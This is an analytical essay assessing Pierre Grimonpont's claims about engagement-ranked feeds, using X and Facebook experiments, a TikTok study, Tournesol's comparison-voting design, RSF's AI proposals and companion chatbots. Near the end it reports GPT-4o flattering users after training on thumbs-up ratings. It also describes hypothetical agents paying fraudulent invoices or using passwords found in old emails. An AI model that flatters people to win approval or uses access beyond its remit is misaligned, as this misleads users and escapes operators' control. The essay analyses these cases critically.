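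The claim that these feeds amplify falsehood needs separate evidence, because a post's emotional tone doesn't show whether it is accurate. Milli and colleagues measured emotion and hostility, and Epstein and colleagues measured values, but neither group checked whether posts were true. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* cites a 2021 finding by Edelson and colleagues that sources of misinformation on Facebook attract disproportionate engagement per follower. A system that ranks by predicted engagement would probably favour such sources, but engagement per follower doesn't measure amplification, and unlike the X audits, the finding doesn't include a comparison with a baseline feed. Of Grimonpont's three adjectives, "divisive" has the best support, "hateful" has some, and "false" has the least.

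### From exposure to opinion

A feed can be full of hostile posts without changing users' views. In the largest early test, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, the change altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In a related experiment, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* attributes to Nyhan and colleagues (2023), showing Facebook users less content from like-minded sources didn't measurably change their attitudes either.

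Although those results seemed favorable to the platforms, an experiment that switches an algorithm off can miss an effect the algorithm has already had. Gauthier and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on X that tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. About half of each group was assigned to the other feed. The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

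| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on made people's views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. This is a small shift for an individual, but it could affect many people on a platform of X's size. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

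The last row of the table may explain why the effect didn't reverse. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and by the end their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never moved. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts she found through it. If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment would have found no effect even if the algorithm had influenced users years earlier. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways a survey doesn't capture, such as a wish for control, and may respond differently to the same posts. Most participants also reported their own compliance, and about 85% said they complied most of the time or always.

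Even so, this is the closest thing to real-world evidence for the preference shifts Russell described. A deployed recommender system changed what some users believed and whom they chose to follow. But nothing in the experiment indicates that it did so to make them more predictable. A system that showed conservative posts simply because people reacted to them could produce the same result.

The experiment found no change in party allegiance or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about their opponents after reading ranked tweets, but they asked right after each tweet, and that irritation may fade long before a survey seven weeks later. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) shifted affective polarization on X by using a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan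 animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. Their result shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about opponents, but the researchers chose that order themselves, so it doesn't show what X's own ranking does.

All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so politicians and newspapers go on writing for the ranked feed. Grimonpont's "selection by the worst" implies that the algorithm does most of its damage by rewarding a certain kind of post. If so, that damage affects both groups in an experiment, and comparing them won't reveal it. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiment. This limitation means the experiments don't rule out Grimonpont's larger claim about public debate, but it isn't evidence for that claim.

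### What the TikTok study says about being trapped

Grimonpont's remark that users are trapped draws on a study by Leonardo Bursztyn, an economist at the University of Chicago, and co-authors. As Grimonpont reports it, users would have to be paid 50 a month to leave on their own but would pay 30 to leave with their friends. He mixes currencies, but his argument depends on this reversal, not the exact amounts.

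If euros and dollars are treated as equal, and a student's present situation, on TikTok with her friends, is valued at zero, then being off TikTok while her friends stay is worth −50 to her, and being off it together with them is worth +30. She isn't using TikTok in either case, so the difference of 80 must come from what her friends do, and it measures the harm of being left out. An economist who looked only at the first figure would conclude that TikTok benefits each student by 50 a month, when on these figures the average student would be better off if nobody she knew had it.

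This supports Grimonpont's use of the word "trapped" for the average student in the study. The study doesn't cover older users or other platforms, and many students may still like TikTok and hate to lose it, even if the average student doesn't. Grimonpont also says that people would like a law to make everyone leave, or at least to make social media safer, which goes beyond what the students were asked. They put a price on leaving together, but weren't offered the option of a safer TikTok, which is closer to what he proposes.

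Having friends on a platform can explain why people stay there, but not why they keep its ranked feed. On X in 2023, anyone could switch to the chronological feed without losing contacts, yet three quarters of the users in the experiment still used the ranked feed. Perhaps they enjoyed it, or had never looked at the setting. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to switch in either direction and found no significant effect on their life satisfaction. Most users of X, then, weren't trapped in the ranked feed as the students were on TikTok, and offering them a chronological feed would probably have changed little because they already had one.

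## His remedies, and what he says about more capable AI

Grimonpont's main remedy would change the default feed. European Union law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users, but RSF says in its 2024 recommendations on AI that very few people choose such a feed when the default maximizes engagement, particularly if the option is hard to find.

He has little faith in teaching users to resist. He told Ara that media literacy programmes are necessary but offer individual solutions to a structural problem, and that not everyone can spend the day checking facts as a journalist would. He added that healthy-eating campaigns don't work at all, since cities are still full of fast-food advertisements. The advertisements show only that the campaigns have competition, but his point about time is good, because a user who checks every post has to give the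 feed even more attention.

### Making platforms amplify quality

Grimonpont's first remedy is to force platforms to amplify quality content. In the earlier example of the town's water supply, the sourced article scored 0.40 and the angry video about the mayor 1.36. To rank the article first, a platform would have to add more than 0.96 to its score or multiply it by more than 3.4. A platform that added only 0.2 could truthfully say it was amplifying quality, but the user would still see the video first. A workable law would therefore have to specify how much amplification it requires and against what baseline.

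It would also have to define quality. Grimonpont concedes that this is difficult but thinks today's feeds are so bad that almost any deliberate design would improve on them. That is too strong, given that the Twitter users in the 2023 audit slightly preferred the ranked feed to the chronological one overall. He suggests that citizens could vote on what counts as quality, or that somebody could check whether a news organisation's journalists follow a code of ethics, cross-check their information and protect their sources. He says that journalists broadly agree on such rules, and that reviewing every item would be impossible and probably undesirable.

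Judging the producer takes little work, because one assessment covers thousands of articles. But it can misjudge individual articles, since a careful newspaper sometimes gets a story wrong and a lone blogger sometimes gets one right. RSF proposes a law based on this kind of test, which would require platforms to make sources more visible if they meet a standard such as the Journalism Trust Initiative. RSF started that initiative, so the law would give weight to its own standard. It argues that intervening is justified because platforms already decide alone how visible sources are. By its figures, Facebook cut the visibility of news sites by 52% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, and X by 27%. The Facebook figure supports Grimonpont's complaint about the platform better than his own garbled figure does.

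RSF also mentions Dylan Page, a young British news influencer who it says gets more regular views on TikTok than the BBC and *The New York Times* combined. A test of working methods could be fair to him if he could apply for certification like anybody else. But it would not cover comedians, cooks or people who post cat videos. News organisations supply only a small part of X's ranked feed, so a rule about news would leave most of the feed unchanged.

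### Letting people vote, and how Tournesol does it

Voting could cover everything else. Tournesol, the project Hoang co-founded, shows how this might work, though it first sought experts' judgements. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a forum post from early 2021, describes the aim as building a large database of judgements on YouTube videos that could steer recommendations towards qualities such as scientific accuracy and entertainment value.

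A contributor compares two videos by moving a slider towards the one she thinks is better on a given criterion. This is easier than grading each video separately, because she doesn't have to decide what 7 out of 10 means. She can also rate her confidence from zero to three stars.

Software then converts her comparisons into scores. Suppose she puts video A 3 points ahead of B, B 3 points ahead of C, and A only 3 points ahead of C. Her answers are inconsistent, since the first two imply that A leads C by 6. A simple program would find the scores whose gaps come closest to her answers: 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. Each gap is one point away from what she said. Tournesol uses a more elaborate statistical model based on the same principle.

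Next, the software combines the scores of different contributors. If four people give a video 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a fifth gives it −100 to bury it, the average is −18.4 but the median, the middle score, is 2. Tournesol uses a method related to the median so that no single account can move a video's score very far. It then ranks videos by their combined scores, and a browser extension can show the top-ranked ones on YouTube's home page without changing YouTube's own ranking.

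The median does not protect against fake accounts once they outnumber honest contributors. If six fake accounts gave the same video −100, the median would be −100 whatever the four honest contributors said. In 2021 Tournesol invited students and researchers to sign up with institutional email addresses so that their judgements would enter the database. This makes fake accounts harder to create but leaves out most of the public. One reader of *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* suggested giving extra weight to people who explain their ratings and adding a button for disputing suspicious ones, though the same fake accounts could press that button too. The project replied that its algorithms were by no means final, and that it might require a comment from anyone who claimed the highest confidence.

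Another obstacle is that volunteers can compare only a small fraction of YouTube's videos. A platform that adopted the method would have to train a model to predict how people would have voted on the rest. The prediction would again be a proxy objective, and creators would learn to make videos that score well on it, although it would probably match people's considered judgement more closely than viewing time does.

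When Grimonpont proposed a vote, Ara's interviewer objected that the result might be frightening in some places. He answered that people would surprise us, because they know perfectly well when they are consuming poor content. The Twitter audit only partly supports him, because feeds re-ranked by users' stated wishes contained about as many attacks on opponents as before. A common vote would produce different results from those personal feeds. In an evenly divided country, a post that one half loves and the other half hates would rank in the middle, below posts that both halves quite like, but in a country with one dominant party, that party's attacks on a minority could win the vote.

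### Verified identities and a public network

Grimonpont told Ara that nobody can solve the problem of fake accounts without strict identity verification. He expects protests but thinks most people would be better off. He argues that almost nobody minds walking around a public square with their face uncovered, and that the internet should be no different.

The comparison leaves out what critics of such schemes fear. Strangers in a square see a person's face, but they don't usually learn the person's name or keep a searchable record of what he or she said there ten years ago. An official who wants to expose corruption, or a gay teenager in a hostile town, may speak online only because nobody can identify them. The objection is awkward for Grimonpont, who works for a press freedom organisation and counts protecting sources among the marks of good journalism.

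A milder scheme would let an outside body confirm that each account belongs to one real person, without giving the name to the platform or other users. That would be enough to protect a Tournesol-style vote from fake accounts. Somebody would still hold the records, and a government could demand them. In the interview, Grimonpont doesn't distinguish between this scheme and one that puts real names on every post.

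Verification also does little about the harm he considers most important, because people who sincerely believe the falsehoods they spread will pass an identity check. Alombert (2024), in *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a note for France's national digital council, asks whether it is reasonable to control what citizens do before trying to limit the platforms' power. She favours tackling the features and business models that capture attention, letting citizens shape recommendation algorithms, and "unbundling" social networks so that other organisations could provide services such as ranking on them. A student could then stay in touch with her friends on TikTok but get her recommendations from another provider.

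That would avoid a weakness in another of Grimonpont's ideas, a public social network. Ara's interviewer pointed out that Bluesky is less toxic than X but has not matched it, and Grimonpont agreed that a better product wouldn't be enough. He would first change the rules so that alternatives can compete. He describes a real public square as one that public authorities maintain under democratic rights. But a government that runs a network could also favour itself there, and he doesn't say in the interview who would stop it.

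All these measures depend on politicians, some of whom owe their success to the current feeds. Grimonpont accepts that this is one reason for the lack of regulation. He replies that politicians have acted against their short-term interests before, and that people broadly agree social media is toxic. He gives no example of politicians doing this, though the European rules on feeds show that legislators will impose at least some duties on platforms.

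### What RSF proposes for AI

RSF's recommendations of June 2024 cover much more than feeds. They list no individual author, so they aren't evidence of Grimonpont's personal views, even though he was RSF's head of AI a year later.

Some of RSF's proposals extend Grimonpont's remedy for feeds to chatbots. RSF wants the law to class any AI system with a structural role in spreading news as high-risk, including chatbots that answer questions about current events. These systems would have to be independently evaluated, favour reliable sources and respect pluralism. RSF cites a finding that Microsoft's Copilot made mistakes in 30% of its answers to factual questions about the 2023 Swiss and German elections, and often attributed the errors to news outlets. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for pluralism than a feed with a hundred posts, so the choice of sources matters more. In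 January 2024, Beckett and colleagues asked how to stop chatbots from splitting the shared supply of information into many separate streams.

Other proposals concern AI in general. RSF says companies and governments spend about a thousand times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safer, and it wants developers to fund safety in proportion to their spending on capability. It would direct 10% of AI companies' annual budgets to international governance and oversight. It calls for an end to the AI arms race, and associates the race in AI weapons with "existential threats to human societies". It also wants the speed of development to depend on people's ability to control the systems.

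RSF mentions the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, but doesn't explicitly ask for one. It does want AI models to meet "provably safe" requirements before release, so that they comply with technical, ethical and legal standards. This might have the same effect as a pause, because nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will always behave ethically, and a regulator who took the phrase literally could not approve any. If RSF means only that models must pass rigorous tests, its position is much more moderate.

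RSF later withdrew from negotiations on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, according to a post shared by Vincent Berthier, its head of technology. RSF objected to the industry's influence and to the lack of guarantees for reliable information.

### Grimonpont on chatbots

Grimonpont's remarks on newer AI, in the June 2025 interview with Ara, are about chatbots. He said major news outlets were making deals with AI companies without any guarantee of integrity or pluralism, repeating the mistake they had made with social networks. He didn't blame them much for the first mistake, because they were short of money and couldn't give up the audience. That February, Reporters Without Borders (2025) had argued that language models go further than earlier technology, because they affect how people produce news as well as how it reaches readers.

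He also warned about companion chatbots, which play a character and talk to the user as a friend or lover. He said thousands of people had already fallen in love with one, and expected lifelike video characters to follow soon. His example was a teenager who killed himself after falling in love with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys from *Game of Thrones*. As Grimonpont tells it, the boy withdrew from his friends, the character invited him into her world, and he took his own life to join her.

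The boy was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, and in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. No trial established what part the chatbot played in his death, so Grimonpont was more certain about the cause than the case justifies. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025.

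Grimonpont put the service's audience at 20 million people, who spend an hour and a half a day on it. That would be 30 million hours a day. His figure for social media is 12.5 billion hours, about 400 times as much. Companions' reach was still small by comparison, so his concern about them must rest on how deeply they affect some users.

He added that 200,000 people signed a petition after an investor bought the company and banned sexual conversations. He seems to be wrong about the purchase, since Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders but didn't buy it. The petition is also hard to reconcile with his description of users as trapped, because the petitioners wanted their characters back and no friends were keeping them there. His remedy for feeds, asking users what they want, might produce more of the companions that worry him.

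Neither the interview nor the publishers' summaries of *Algocratie* mention general AI (systems that could match people at most intellectual tasks), humans losing control of AI, extinction or a pause in AI development. He may have discussed these subjects in the book itself or in talks, but no dated statement by him on any of them has turned up.

### From feeds to agents

Hoang did connect feeds directly to general AI. According to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, he thought YouTube's algorithm was highly likely to become a general AI within about ten years. The post's author was less convinced than Hoang, but gives three reasons to take the idea seriously: better recommendations earn money, the system can learn from an enormous stock of videos of human behaviour, and Google can pay for bigger models.

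A commenter replied that a recommender with a very large model might cost more to run than it earned. GPT-3 cost around 6 cents per thousand tokens (word fragments), while a YouTube creator made 1 to 3 cents per advertisement watched. The commenter also expected a company trying to build general AI to succeed first. Hoang's ten years aren't over, but this second objection looks right so far, because the most capable systems of 2026 grew out of language models.

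Feeds are more useful as a precedent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed even their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

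A thumbs-up is a proxy objective, as a click was for YouTube. People tend to approve of both helpful answers and praise, so a model trained for approval can give either. Grimonpont's critics at the platforms might note that a thumbs-up measures satisfaction, which YouTube presents as the remedy for the faults of viewing time. That measure failed here because people rated single answers, while the harm came from flattery over many conversations.

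The release also resembles the history of feeds. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Commercial pressure is harder to show. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a product people liked, but it didn't say in its account that money decided the matter, and it reversed the change much faster than YouTube moved from clicks to viewing time.

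The precedent is weaker for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser or an email account. A recommender system can only rank existing items. If it ranks a bad video first, the viewer can still ignore it, and most of the harm Grimonpont describes builds up over billions of small choices. An agent with access to a company's accounts could pay a fraudulent invoice before anyone could refuse. It could also take a step its operator never considered, such as using a password it found in an old email.

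This changes what counts as good evidence. Researchers can audit X by comparing thousands of posts in two feeds, because they are looking for average differences. But an average can hide a rare, serious failure, such as an agent that behaves well 9,999 times and then deletes a hospital's records. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

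Most of Grimonpont's remedies have no obvious use against such failures. Citizens can vote on which of two videos deserves more viewers, but not on each command an agent is about to run. An agent working on a company's accounts also has no feed in which to amplify anything. But RSF's demands for independent evaluation, money for safety research and liability for developers would apply to both kinds of system.
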